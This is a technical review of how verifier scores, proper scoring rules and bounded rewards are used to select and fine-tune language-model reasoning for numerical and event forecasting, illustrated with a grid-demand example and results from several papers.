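# Using verifier scores to select and train language-model reasoning for numerical forecasting

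## What a verifier can score, and when

A large language model can forecast a quantity by writing out its reasoning in prose and ending with a number. Because the model picks its words partly at random, a second run on the same question usually produces different reasoning and a different number. Researchers take advantage of this variety by sampling many answers to one question, scoring each, and either using the best-scoring answer or training the model to write more like it. A verifier is anything that supplies the score. The approach comes from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer within seconds. Nobody can check a forecast until the period it covers has passed, and that delay causes much of the difficulty.

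Suppose the operator of a regional electricity grid wants to forecast next week's average demand. It gives a language model the recent demand figures, the weather forecast and the calendar, and runs the same question eight times. Each run produces a candidate, made up of a reasoning trace and its final forecast. One trace starts from this week's average of 44 gigawatts, lowers it because a heat wave should break on Tuesday and Thursday is a public holiday, and ends at 42.3. Another is based on the heat lasting and ends at 47.0. The other six forecasts lie between 41.2 and 44.6. The part of a trace that describes how demand should develop (the heat breaks, the holiday lowers consumption) is its plan. To schedule its power stations, the operator needs to reduce the eight forecasts to one.

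### Event probabilities and series of values

The grid operator needs to forecast a quantity. Other forecasting questions are about whether an event will happen, and the two kinds have mostly separate literatures. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) formulate both as one problem. At time t, the forecaster has an information set I(t), containing only what was available before t, and must report a distribution over a target that nobody has yet observed.

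For a series, the target is the next H values, and the forecast is a distribution p(y(T+1), …, y(T+H) | I(T)) or a summary of it, such as a single expected value for each step. For example, H = 1 for next week's average demand and H = 7 for its seven daily averages. For an event, the target Z equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the forecast is the probability P(Z = 1 | I(t)). The question must also specify a rule for deciding what counts as a yes and a date, later than t, on which the rule applies. An example is "Will demand exceed 55 gigawatts in any hour next week?"

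Numerical questions can be converted into yes-or-no questions fairly easily. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point out that a forecaster can divide the range of a continuous quantity into intervals and ask a yes-or-no question about each. They also observe that work on training language models to forecast events had concentrated on yes-or-no questions. The distinction still matters for verification, because a demand forecast can be wrong by a little or a lot, whereas the outcome of an event question can only be 0 or 1.

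### Outcome scores, judges and consistency checks

An outcome score is a number computed from the forecast and the outcome. If demand turns out to average 43.0 gigawatts, the candidate that ended at 42.3 missed by 0.7 and the one that ended at 47.0 missed by 4.0. Scoring probabilities or whole distributions takes more careful formulas, but the inputs are the same. The calculation does not use the reasoning trace, so two candidates with the same forecast get the same score even if one trace is careful and the other is nonsense.

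A judge is a language model that scores a candidate by reading it. It can read the question, the trace, the forecast and any evidence the forecasting model collected, but not the outcome. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for a model that searches the web before it forecasts. The judge scores each stretch of research under five headings: the searches, the handling of evidence, the inference, the basis for the probability, and the accuracy of the running notes. Each heading has three criteria worth 0, 1 or 2 points. Dividing a heading's total by six gives a score between 0 and 1, and the reward is the average of the five scores. If the judge finds a fabricated fact or an invalid probability, the reward is −1 regardless of the other scores.

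A judge can also score numbers that come with no trace. In *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026), a time-series foundation model (a model pretrained on many numerical series) generates possible continuations of a series, and a language model scores them from 0 to 9. Either judge can give its score on the day of the forecast.

The third kind of verifier, a consistency check, tests whether the forecast matches the reasoning in the trace. If a trace predicts that demand will fall 4 percent from 44 gigawatts, the forecast should be about 42.2, so a forecast of 46 fails. A few lines of code can run the test when the trace includes the numbers, but a language model has to interpret a phrase like "slightly lower". Such failures do occur, and Xu and colleagues warn that a coherent trace may not be faithful, because a model can state a conclusion that its earlier steps do not support. Forecasting researchers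 also use "consistency" for agreement between answers to related questions, which is tested by comparing several forecasts with each other rather than one forecast with its own trace. Lee and colleagues give the example of a political candidate's chances of losing by April and after April, which should sum to 100 percent and often do not.

Passing a consistency check is weak evidence that a forecast is accurate. The 47.0 forecast follows from a trace based on the assumption that the heat will last. If the heat breaks, the forecast will be wrong even though it is consistent with the trace.

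### The outcome score comes too late to choose today's forecast

Of these verifiers, only the outcome score measures accuracy directly, but it is not yet available when the operator has to choose. In *FutureWorld* (2026), an environment for training forecasting models on live questions, each record starts with the question, the time of the prediction, the searches and the final probability. At a scheduled resolution time, the software tries to retrieve the outcome. If it succeeds, it adds the outcome to the record and computes the reward. The wait can take months. Lee and colleagues use a question about a SpaceX launch that was asked on December 12, 2023, and resolved on March 14, 2024.

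Researchers can avoid the wait by using questions that have already resolved. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, the researchers picked a random date between the market's opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model only news headlines from before that date to keep the outcome hidden. This precaution can fail because a search tool may misdate an article, or because the outcome may be in the model's original training data, in which case the model is recalling the answer rather than forecasting it.

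With that caution, the grid operator can sample eight candidates for each of last year's 52 weeks, compute 416 outcome scores, and use them to decide which traces the model should learn from. It cannot compute outcome scores for next week's candidates. Suppose a report gives the best of eight forecasts an average error of half a gigawatt. If someone picked the best forecast after seeing the outcome, that figure is the lowest error that selecting among the eight could achieve, and no operator could have obtained it at the time.

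Past outcome scores can be used indirectly, to train a judge that can score new candidates before their outcomes exist. This approach is based on earlier work in mathematics.

### How mathematics came to use verifiers

*Best-of-Evidence* (2026) describes best-of-N selection as sampling several candidates, scoring each with a proxy for quality and returning the highest-scoring one. The method does not change the model that generates the candidates. All the extra computation goes into sampling and scoring, and the result can be no better than the best candidate in the sample.

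Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained the proxy. They assembled GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and proceeded as follows:

1. They fine-tuned a language model, the generator, briefly on the training problems.
2. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution as correct or incorrect by its final answer alone.
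3. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict from a problem and a solution the probability that the solution was correct.

For each new problem, the generator produced 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score. With enough training problems, this improved performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have. It did not help when there were few training problems.

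Two of Cobbe and colleagues' observations matter for forecasting. First, some solutions reached the right answer through flawed reasoning but were still labeled correct in the verifier's training data. Second, performance with their 6-billion-parameter model rose up to about 400 candidate solutions per problem and then began to fall. They suggest that a large enough search turns up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

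Some earlier methods fine-tuned the generator on its own solutions that reached the right answer and discarded the rest. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) also used the incorrect solutions. It fine-tuned the generator on correct solutions and trained a verifier on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem, teaching it to tell them apart. After three rounds, each with 16 new solutions per problem, accuracy on mathematics and programming tests was 4 to 17 percentage points higher than with earlier methods. Most of the benefit of selecting among candidates with the verifier came from roughly the first 16.

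Hosseini and colleagues also worked out how to measure best-of-k without repeating the sampling many times. Take N candidates, sort them by verifier score from the highest down, and let α(i) be 1 if candidate i is correct and 0 if not, counting from i = 0. Then

Best-of-k = [ Σ C(N−i−1, k−1) · α(i) ] / C(N, k), summed from i = 0 to N−k,

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. Each term counts the groups of k in which candidate i has the top score. With eight candidates and k = 2 there are 28 pairs. The top-ranked candidate wins 7 of them, the next wins 6, and so on down to the seventh, which wins one. Nothing in the formula requires α to be a matter of right and wrong. Put each candidate's forecast error in its place and the result is the expected error of a forecast chosen by best-of-k, which is what the grid operator would want to know about a verifier it had tried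 on last year's weeks.

### One outcome is a single draw

The formula also applies to forecasting, but the labels are less reliable. A word problem has a fixed answer, so sound reasoning with correct arithmetic always reaches it. The labels Cobbe and colleagues used were therefore misleading almost only when bad reasoning reached the right answer by luck. (They estimated that fewer than 2 percent of the problems contained errors.) A forecast is scored against just one of the many ways the week could have gone, so the outcome can also make sound reasoning look wrong. If a power line fails and a large factory shuts down, a candidate whose trace misread the calendar may beat one that weighed everything correctly, because its forecast was the lowest.

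Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of a die roll. The correct probability of a six is 1/6, but the outcome is either 1 or 0. When a six comes up, a forecast of 100% gets the highest reward and the correct forecast gets a poor one. Under a sound scoring formula, a forecast of 1/6 gets the best average reward, even though it never gets the maximum on any single roll.

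The number of questions needed to tell a better forecaster from a worse one depends on the gap between them. Suppose the true chance of demand passing 55 gigawatts is 70 percent, and one forecaster gives 70 percent while another gives 40. The worse forecast is closer to the outcome whenever demand doesn't pass 55 gigawatts, which happens 30 percent of the time. Over 25 independent questions like this, the chance that the worse forecaster is closer on more than half of them falls to about 2 percent. But independent questions are hard to get. Seven daily demand figures from one week are affected by the same weather, so they are closer to one draw than to seven. Lee and colleagues add that many events have few similar events to average over.

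Levy measured how this noise affects training. He trained a small model on GSM8K problems with answers between 25 and 75, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same question. In one version, the reward depended on distance from the true answer. In another, he treated the true answer as a percentage and replaced it with the result of one weighted coin flip, so that an answer of 40 became 100 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. In a third, the reward depended only on correct format. Accuracy against the original answers was 0.75 after training on true answers, about 0.65 after training on coin flips and about 0.675 after training on the format reward alone.

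Levy concludes that the noisy feedback was harmful in most cases. That seems a little strong, since the shortfall against the format reward is no larger than the coin-flip runs' standard deviation of 0.025. The shortfall against true answers is four times as large and harder to dismiss. Levy writes in a note added in October 2026 that he had not used a change to GRPO that later proved to improve calibration, and that this weakens his outcome-based results. Turtel and colleagues did make such a change and obtained better forecasts by training on real outcomes, so a model can evidently learn something from single outcomes.

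Chai and colleagues looked for the same problem in live forecasts. They manually checked 150 research traces on 30 Polymarket questions for errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported jumps in probability. Traces with errors picked the correct outcome about as often as traces without them. Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes cannot reveal errors of reasoning. But the comparison rests on only 30 separate outcomes, so it supports a narrower claim, that whether one forecast came out right is weak evidence of the quality of its trace. Some of the errors may also have had little effect on the forecast.

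All of this noise affects a judge trained on forecast outcomes. A judge can avoid it only by using no outcomes and scoring something other than accuracy. The choice of verifier at each stage therefore depends on what information is available as well as what the score measures.

| Stage | Verifier available | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Building training data from past weeks | Outcome score; judge and consistency check as additional filters | Which candidates the model should learn from |
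| Reinforcement learning | Outcome score once the question resolves; judge or consistency check at once | Which reasoning to make more likely |
| Forecasting next week | Judge, including one trained on past outcomes; consistency check | Which of the eight candidates to use |
| After next week has passed | Outcome score | Whether the selection method improved the forecast |

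## Turning a forecast and its outcome into a score

The formula for an outcome score determines which forecast does best on average. Suppose a quantity will be 0 with probability 0.6 or 2 with probability 0.4. A forecaster who knows these odds and must give a single number could reasonably answer 0, the more likely value, or 0.8, the mean. Some formulas favor 0 and others 0.8, and training a model on a score pushes its forecasts toward the answer that score favors.

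### Scores for a single number

If x is the forecast and y is the outcome, the absolute error is |x − y| and the squared error is (x − y)². The grid operator's forecasts of 42.3 and 47.0 gigawatts missed by 0.7 and 4.0, so their squared errors are 0.49 and 16. The second miss is about 6 times as large as the first in absolute error and 33 times as large in squared error. For a series, these errors are usually averaged over the steps to give the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean squared error (MSE).

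The mean has the lowest expected squared error. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, restate the standard proof. If the outcome Y has mean μ, then

E[(x − Y)²] = (x − μ)² + Var(Y).

The variance does not depend on x, so the best choice is x = μ. For absolute error, the best choice is the median, the value with half the probability on each side. If more than half the probability lies above x, raising x slightly reduces the error more often than it increases it, so the expected error falls until x reaches the median. In the example above, the expected squared error is 0.96 for a forecast of 0.8 and 1.60 for a forecast of 0. The expected absolute errors are 0.96 and 0.80, so 0 is the better forecast under absolute error.

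Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the absolute error by the error of a naive seasonal forecast on the history:

MASE = [ (1/H) Σ |x(T+h) − y(T+h)| ] / [ (1/(T−m)) Σ |y(t) − y(t−m)| ]

The upper sum runs over the H forecast steps, and the lower sum runs over the history from t = m+1 to T, where m is the length of a season. Daily demand has a weekly pattern, so m = 7, and the denominator is the average absolute error of the naive method, which forecasts each past day with the value from a week earlier. If that error is 1.4 gigawatts and a candidate's daily forecasts miss by 0.7 on average, its MASE is 0.5. The forecast doesn't affect the denominator, so MASE favors the median, as absolute error does. A value below 1 means that the forecast's average error was smaller than the naive method's average error in the past. The forecast may not have beaten the naive method in the same week,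 which may be unusually easy or hard to predict.

### Probabilities and whole distributions

For an event, the Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The Brier score is proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. To prove it, suppose the forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. The expected score is

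q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the term (p − q)² depends on the report, and it is zero exactly when p = q, so every other report has a worse expected score. If the true chance of demand passing 55 gigawatts is 70 percent, a forecast of 70 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and a forecast of 40 percent has an expected score of 0.30.

Absolute error is not proper for probabilities. If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected error is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which equals q + p(1 − 2q). When q is above one half, this falls as p rises, so the best report is 100 percent. With q = 0.7, the expected error is 0.42 for an honest report of 70 percent and 0.30 for a report of 100 percent. Rewarding a model for low absolute error would therefore train it to round its probabilities to 0 or 1.

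The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies to a whole distribution F over a quantity:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are independent draws from F. The CRPS is the average distance from a draw to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws, so a forecaster is not penalized for reporting real uncertainty. If F puts all its probability on one value, the CRPS is the absolute error. The CRPS is proper too, because its expected value is lowest when F is the true distribution. In the example with outcomes 0 and 2, reporting the true odds gives an expected CRPS of 0.48, compared with 0.80 for a forecast that is certain of 0 and 0.96 for one that is certain of 0.8.

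A language model usually gives one number per run, but several runs form a distribution. Park and colleagues use the example of three answers, 3, 4 and 8, to a question whose true answer is 5. The answers' average distance from the truth is 2. Half the average distance between answers, taken over all nine ordered pairs including each answer with itself, is 1.11. The CRPS of the group is the difference between these two numbers, 0.89.

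### Why training often uses a bounded error

The simplest reward is the negative of the error, but it has no lower limit, so one absurd forecast can obscure the differences among the good ones. The problem is acute in GRPO, which measures each reward in standard deviations from its group's average. *REATS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains a small language model to combine the forecasts of several numerical models by giving each a percentage weight. Its raw score, δ, is the MSE from the chosen weights minus the MSE from the best possible weights, which can be computed once the outcome is known.

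Suppose five candidates have δ values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0. If the reward is −δ, the worst candidate inflates the standard deviation so much that the best two are only 0.012 standard deviations apart. Zhang and colleagues instead use 1/(1 + 20δ), which lies between 0 and 1 and widens the gap to 0.379 standard deviations.

Bounding the reward also makes it easier to interpret. *From Critic to Confidence* (Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to predict the reward an answer will receive and uses the prediction as a confidence level. A reward with a known maximum converts directly to a scale from 0 to 1.

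Bounding the error can change which forecast is best, however. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning*, use the reward

2(1 − 1/(1 + exp(−2·MSE))),

with the MSE computed on normalized series. The reward is 1 at zero error, about 0.24 at an MSE of 1, and 0.005 at an MSE of 3. Now return to the outcome that is 0 with probability 0.6 or 2 with probability 0.4. Forecasting the mean, 0.8, gives an MSE of 0.64 or 1.44 and a reward of 0.44 or 0.11, which averages about 0.30. Forecasting 0 earns 1 with probability 0.6 and almost nothing otherwise, an average of about 0.60. The reward is based on squared error, yet it favors the likelier value over the mean by two to one.

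In that example 0 is also the median, but the best forecast can differ from the median. Suppose the quantity is 0 with probability 0.4, and 2 or 4 with probability 0.3 each. The median is 2, but forecasting 2 scores about 0.30 on average and forecasting 0 scores about 0.40. Once a miss is large, making it larger barely lowers the score, so the best strategy is to forecast the value most likely to be nearly right.

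The distortion is worst when the plausible outcomes are widely spread. Near zero error the curve is almost a straight line, so the reward behaves like ordinary squared error. If the two outcomes were 0 and 0.2 instead of 0 and 2, forecasting the mean would earn 0.990 and forecasting 0 would earn 0.984. For the grid operator, the most uncertain weeks are those when a heat wave may or may not break, and a hedged forecast might be the most useful one in those weeks.

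The reciprocal reward in REATS has the same property in a stronger form. Suppose one numerical model forecasts 0, another forecasts 2, and the probabilities are again 0.6 and 0.4. Weights that produce the mean give an average reward of about 0.06, while putting all the weight on the model that forecasts 0 gives about 0.60. This is awkward for a method meant to combine forecasts, but gaps this large should be rare in practice, since the finished system's average MSE was only about 0.1.

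### Other reward designs

Zhang and colleagues measure error relative to the best available weights, which removes the error that no choice of weights could have avoided. In a chaotic week, an MSE of 3.0 gets the full score if the best weights would also have had an MSE of 3.0, whereas Zhou and colleagues' formula gives it a score near zero. The adjustment makes sense only when the system selects from a fixed set of forecasts, because a model that writes its own number has no best weights to be compared with.

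*Reasoning on Time-Series for Financial Technical Analysis* (Koa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewards stock-price forecasts with 1/(λ × squared error), where λ is a constant. The reward approaches zero as the error grows, but it has no upper limit. With λ = 1, the demand forecast of 42.3 gets about 2, the forecast of 47.0 gets 0.06, and a forecast that missed by 0.01 would get 10,000. For a single continuous quantity, the expected reward is infinite, because as the error shrinks, the reward grows faster than the probability of such a close forecast falls. The paper sums the squared errors over several trading days, which reduces the problem because every day's forecast would have to be nearly exact to produce a huge reward. Still, this formula amplifies luck more than any of the others because it rewards near-exact forecasts so heavily.

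Dhaliwal and colleagues compare three rewards for estimating the carbohydrates in a meal and the price of an appliance from text descriptions. The scoring problem is the same as in forecasting, although these quantities are existing facts. The linear reward is minus the absolute error, which favors answering with the median. The Gaussian reward is 8·exp(−error²/200), which favors the mean when errors are small and the most likely region when they are large. The binary reward is 1 for an answer within 7.5 grams or 5 dollars of the truth and 0 otherwise.

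A model can also state a distribution directly. In *GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads two versions of a program for a graphics processor and forecasts how much faster one will run than the other. It assigns probabilities to eight ordered ranges of speedup. With p(b) for the probability of range b, and F(k) for the total probability of ranges 1 to k, the scores are

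Brier = ½ Σ (p(b) − 1[b = y])², summed over the eight ranges,

CRPS = (1/7) Σ (F(k) − 1[y ≤ k])², summed from k = 1 to 7,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. Suppose the correct range is the fourth and a forecast gives it 0.6. If the other 0.4 is on the fifth range, the Brier score is 0.16 and the CRPS is 0.023. Moving that 0.4 to the eighth range leaves the Brier score at 0.16 but raises the CRPS to 0.091. Only the CRPS takes the order of the ranges into account.

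Khan and colleagues subtract one of these scores from 1 and add a point if the range with the highest probability is correct. The score remains proper with the extra point because an honest forecast also gives the most likely range the highest probability. Adding a compatible reward like this is safer than applying a nonlinear function to a proper score.

Park and colleagues reward a group of 12 sampled answers according to its CRPS, then credit each answer with the amount by which the group's CRPS would worsen without it. In their example, the answers are 3, 4 and 8 and the true answer is 5. Removing either the 4 or the 8 raises the CRPS from 0.89 to 1.25, while removing the 3 raises it only to 1.00. The 8 gets the same credit as the 4, despite a squared error of 9 against 1, because it is the only answer above the truth. Scoring each answer separately by squared error would push all 12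 toward the same number. With a finite sample, the formula understates the spread term, by one part in 12 with 12 answers, so it slightly favors answers that are too close together.

| Reward | Highest value | Value as the error grows | What has the best expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, S-shaped curve of MSE | 1 | Approaches 0 | The mean if plausible outcomes are close together, the likeliest region if they are far apart |
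| Zhang and colleagues, 1/(1 + 20δ) | 1 | Approaches 0 | As above, for weighted combinations |
| Dhaliwal and colleagues, Gaussian | 8 | Approaches 0 | As above |
| Dhaliwal and colleagues, linear | 0 | Falls without limit | The median |
| Koa and colleagues, inverse squared error | No limit | Approaches 0 | The forecast most likely to be almost exact |
| Khan and colleagues, correct range plus Brier or CRPS | 2 | Reaches 0 | The true distribution |
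| Park and colleagues, CRPS of a group | 0 | Falls without limit | The true distribution, approximately |

### Experiments that changed only the score

The clearest finding is that graded rewards work better than a binary, pass-or-fail reward. In Dhaliwal and colleagues' tests, both the linear and the Gaussian reward gave a lower MAE than the binary reward in all four combinations of task and model size. With the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, the MAE on carbohydrates was 14.6 grams for the binary reward, 11.1 for the linear and 11.5 for the Gaussian.

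The choice between linear and Gaussian rewards is harder to settle. The linear reward did better in three of the four combinations, as expected when the test uses absolute error. But when Dhaliwal and colleagues varied the width of the Gaussian curve from 8 to 12, the MAE was 15.9, 12.1, 11.7, 13.9 and 12.2. They describe these results as relatively stable, but the swings look more like variation between training runs, and they are far larger than the 0.4-gram difference between the linear and Gaussian rewards on this task.

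Zhang and colleagues compared their reciprocal reward with an exponential curve, a straight line cut off at zero, and plain −δ. The reciprocal gave the lowest MSE on both datasets they used, exchange rates and electricity use. Each curve had its own steepness setting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape. Against −δ, the MSE fell from 0.175 to 0.159 on exchange rates and from 0.150 to 0.146 on electricity. On a third dataset, weather, the drop was proportionally much larger, from 0.017 to 0.006, but the main results for the same method give 0.021. The discrepancy is probably due to the default version's secondary reward for matching the best weights, which Zhang and colleagues found unhelpful on the weather data. The bounded curve seems to help modestly, but other parts of the reward can cancel the gain.

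Zhou and colleagues compared four error measures in their reward. MSE worked best, followed by MAE. Percentage error and dynamic time warping, which compares the shapes of two series while allowing shifts in time, brought little benefit. The comparison may favor MSE because it is also their main test measure.

Their full reward has extra terms for trend, seasonal pattern and the timing of peaks and troughs, all computed from the forecast and the outcome. Removing the MSE term raised the test error on one electricity dataset from 5.9 to 10.1. Removing the term for peaks and troughs raised it to 7.9, more than removing either the trend or the seasonal term did. The MSE term is nearly flat for poor forecasts, so the extra terms may account for most of the difference in reward between a bad forecast and a worse one.

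Rewards that score distributions have given mixed results. Park and colleagues trained the same model to predict properties of programs and molecules, using either the group CRPS or the negative squared error as the reward. The CRPS reward gave lower errors on all five datasets, by under 1 percent to about 8 percent. It improved uncertainty estimates much more. After the same correction to both methods, the share of 90 percent intervals that contained the truth was off by an average of 42 percentage points with the squared-error reward and 3 with the CRPS reward. Adding a bonus for varied answers did not reproduce the gains. These tasks have fixed answers, and the model answered without writing out its reasoning, so the result may not carry over to reasoning about future events.

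In Khan and colleagues' experiment the Brier score did better than the CRPS, which surprised them, because the CRPS gives credit for near misses. They compared each trained model with the original on three measures:

| Reward | Change in speedup recovered (percentage points) | Change in calibration error | Change in forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct range only | −1.29 | −0.031 | +0.118 |
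| Correct range plus CRPS | −1.05 | −0.025 | +0.100 |
| Correct range plus Brier | +2.06 | −0.106 | +0.130 |

"Speedup recovered" compares the fastest program among those the model ranks highest with the fastest program overall. The original model's value had a standard deviation of 3.85 points over three repeats, so the differences in that column could be noise. The improvement in calibration with the Brier reward and the increase in forecast error under all three rewards are both well outside the noise. Khan and colleagues compute forecast error from the single most likely range, so it can rise when training changes which range is most likely, even if the distribution as a whole has improved.

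### Differences in scale

Errors in original units cannot be averaged across unrelated series. Zhou and colleagues' model has an MSE of 0.0007 on stock data and about 16,000 on one air-quality dataset, so an average would reflect the air-quality data almost entirely. Zhou and colleagues therefore normalize the series before computing the reward, but the model still reads and writes the original numbers. MASE avoids the problem by dividing by past errors, but it becomes unstable when the history barely changes, because the denominator is then close to zero. Percentage errors are unstable for the same reason when the outcome is near zero.

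Bounded rewards are especially sensitive to units. Under Zhou and colleagues' formula, a miss of 0.7 gigawatts has a squared error of 0.49 and gets a reward of about 0.55, while the same miss expressed as 700 megawatts has a squared error of 490,000 and gets a reward of zero. If the reward were a plain negative error, the change of units would cancel out in GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation and so removes any common factor. A bounded reward flattens large errors before that division, so the change of units no longer cancels out.

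A fixed tolerance causes a similar problem within a single dataset. Under Dhaliwal and colleagues' Gaussian reward, a forecast that is off by 10 dollars earns 61 percent of the maximum whether the appliance costs 15 dollars or 500. Khan and colleagues avoid this by forecasting a ratio of running times and spacing the ranges evenly on a logarithmic scale.

### Outputs without a usable forecast

Some candidates contain too few numbers, weights that do not add up to 100 percent, or no number that software can extract. Excluding them from the training data would do nothing to discourage these faults, so each design gives them a low reward. Zhou and colleagues give −1 for a missing or malformed answer section, plus a bonus of up to 0.1 in proportion to the number of values supplied. Zhang and colleagues subtract 0.5 for invalid weights. Khan and colleagues give zero, the same reward as the worst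 possible forecast.

A perfect answer scores 0 under a negative-error reward, so it would be a serious mistake to score an unreadable output 0 as well. In their squared-error baseline, Park and colleagues give unreadable outputs the lowest reward in the batch. Dhaliwal and colleagues chose a score of −500 for such outputs under their linear reward, based on the largest errors they had seen, and 0 under their Gaussian and binary rewards.

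The size of this penalty may affect behavior outside the task. Dhaliwal and colleagues gave their carbohydrate models 500 general instructions unrelated to food and counted how often the models produced a carbohydrate estimate anyway. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the rate was 29.2 percent after training with the linear reward, 7.6 percent with the Gaussian and 1 percent with the binary. They suspect that the −500 penalty taught the model to produce a number whatever the prompt. But the model already did this 33 percent of the time before training, so the large penalty may have preserved an existing tendency that the other rewards removed.

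## Choosing past reasoning by how its forecast turned out

The simplest way to use outcome scores is to choose a model's training data with them, which is called hindsight selection. For each week of last year, the grid operator can keep whichever of the eight candidates had the forecast closest to the outcome, then train the model to write more like those. This requires no human-written reasoning and works with ordinary fine-tuning software, but the model learns from lucky traces as readily as from sound ones.

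### From resolved questions to a fine-tuned model

Hindsight selection is a form of rejection sampling, an idea that *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) traces back to the mathematician John von Neumann in 1951. For forecasting, the steps are as follows:

1. Collect questions that have resolved, and reconstruct what a forecaster could have known on some earlier date.
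2. Sample several candidates for each question, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Compute each candidate's outcome score.
4. Keep the best candidate, or every candidate that beats some threshold, or a pair made up of a better candidate and a worse one.
5. Fine-tune the model on what remains. The input is the question and the evidence from step 1, without the outcome.

With single candidates, fine-tuning raises the probability of each word in the kept trace, given the question and the words before it. It treats every kept trace as a fully correct example and does not use the rejected ones.

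Pairs call for a different formula. The usual one is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) gives the standard loss for a winning trace s⁺ and a losing trace s⁻:

L = −log σ( β log[π(s⁺)/π₀(s⁺)] − β log[π(s⁻)/π₀(s⁻)] )

Here π(s) is the probability the model in training gives to a trace s, π₀(s) is the probability the original model gave it, σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and β is a constant. The two models are identical at the start, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's lowers the loss to 0.626. The outcome scores only determine which trace is s⁺ and don't appear in the formula.

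Fine-tuning of this kind can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) first fine-tuned a small model on forecasting traces that a stronger model, Grok-3-Mini, generated for 10,000 news questions at a cost of $15. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy further.

### Halawi and colleagues: keeping forecasts that beat the crowd

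*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied hindsight selection to yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms. These platforms combine their users' forecasts into a crowd prediction, which is usually better than most individual forecasts. For each training question, the researchers retrieved two sets of news articles and gave each set to two language models with four prompts, producing 16 candidates. They kept a candidate only if its Brier score was lower than the crowd's.

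They recognized that this rule could make the model overconfident, so they discarded any candidate more than 0.15 away from the crowd prediction and trained the model to output the average of the candidate's forecast and the crowd's. For example, if the crowd predicted 0.60 and the event happened, a candidate at 0.95 would be discarded despite its excellent Brier score. A candidate at 0.70 would be kept, with its forecast changed to 0.65.

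Of 73,632 traces, 13,253 (18 percent) met these conditions, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent. Their finished system combined three forecasts from the fine-tuned model with three from a newer version of GPT-4 without fine-tuning. Its Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.186 when all the forecasts came from the newer version and 0.149 for the crowd. Removing news retrieval as well as the fine-tuned model raised the score to 0.206, so retrieval mattered more than fine-tuning.

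The gain of 0.007 is two to three times the standard error, which Halawi and colleagues say probably understates the uncertainty. The cause of the gain is also unclear. Every training target was half crowd prediction, so the model may have learned to guess the crowd's forecast, which is useful but different from recognizing good reasoning. Fine-tuning a second model on candidates chosen at random from within 0.15 of the crowd, with the same averaging, could separate the two explanations.

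The precautions seem to have prevented overconfidence. On the validation questions, most of the system's calibration error came from forecasts that were too cautious. Halawi and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the underlying models hedge.

### Turtel and colleagues: ranking pairs by closeness to the outcome

A year later, *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025) selected reasoning without using crowd forecasts. It preceded Turtel and Franklin's reinforcement learning study on Polymarket, described above. The study used 9,800 Polymarket questions for training and 2,300 later ones for testing. It trained two small models, Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, each with 14 billion parameters. Each model answered a question once and then tried up to four more times to produce a different forecast, which gave a pair of traces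 for 9,427 questions. The study then used DPO to train the models to prefer the trace whose probability was closer to the outcome. For example, if the event did not happen, a trace that forecast 4 percent was preferred to one that forecast 8 percent.

Their most useful addition was a control, a second copy of each model fine-tuned on the same pairs but with the winner chosen at random. Both copies were trained on the same traces and news, so any advantage over the control must come from the ranking.

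| Model | Brier score before training | After training on random winners | After training on true winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

Both models did significantly better than their controls, and about as well as the much larger GPT-4o, which scored 0.196. Phi-4's control showed a third of the improvement. Turtel and colleagues suggest that Phi-4 picked up facts from the news summaries, since its original training data ended earlier than DeepSeek-R1's.

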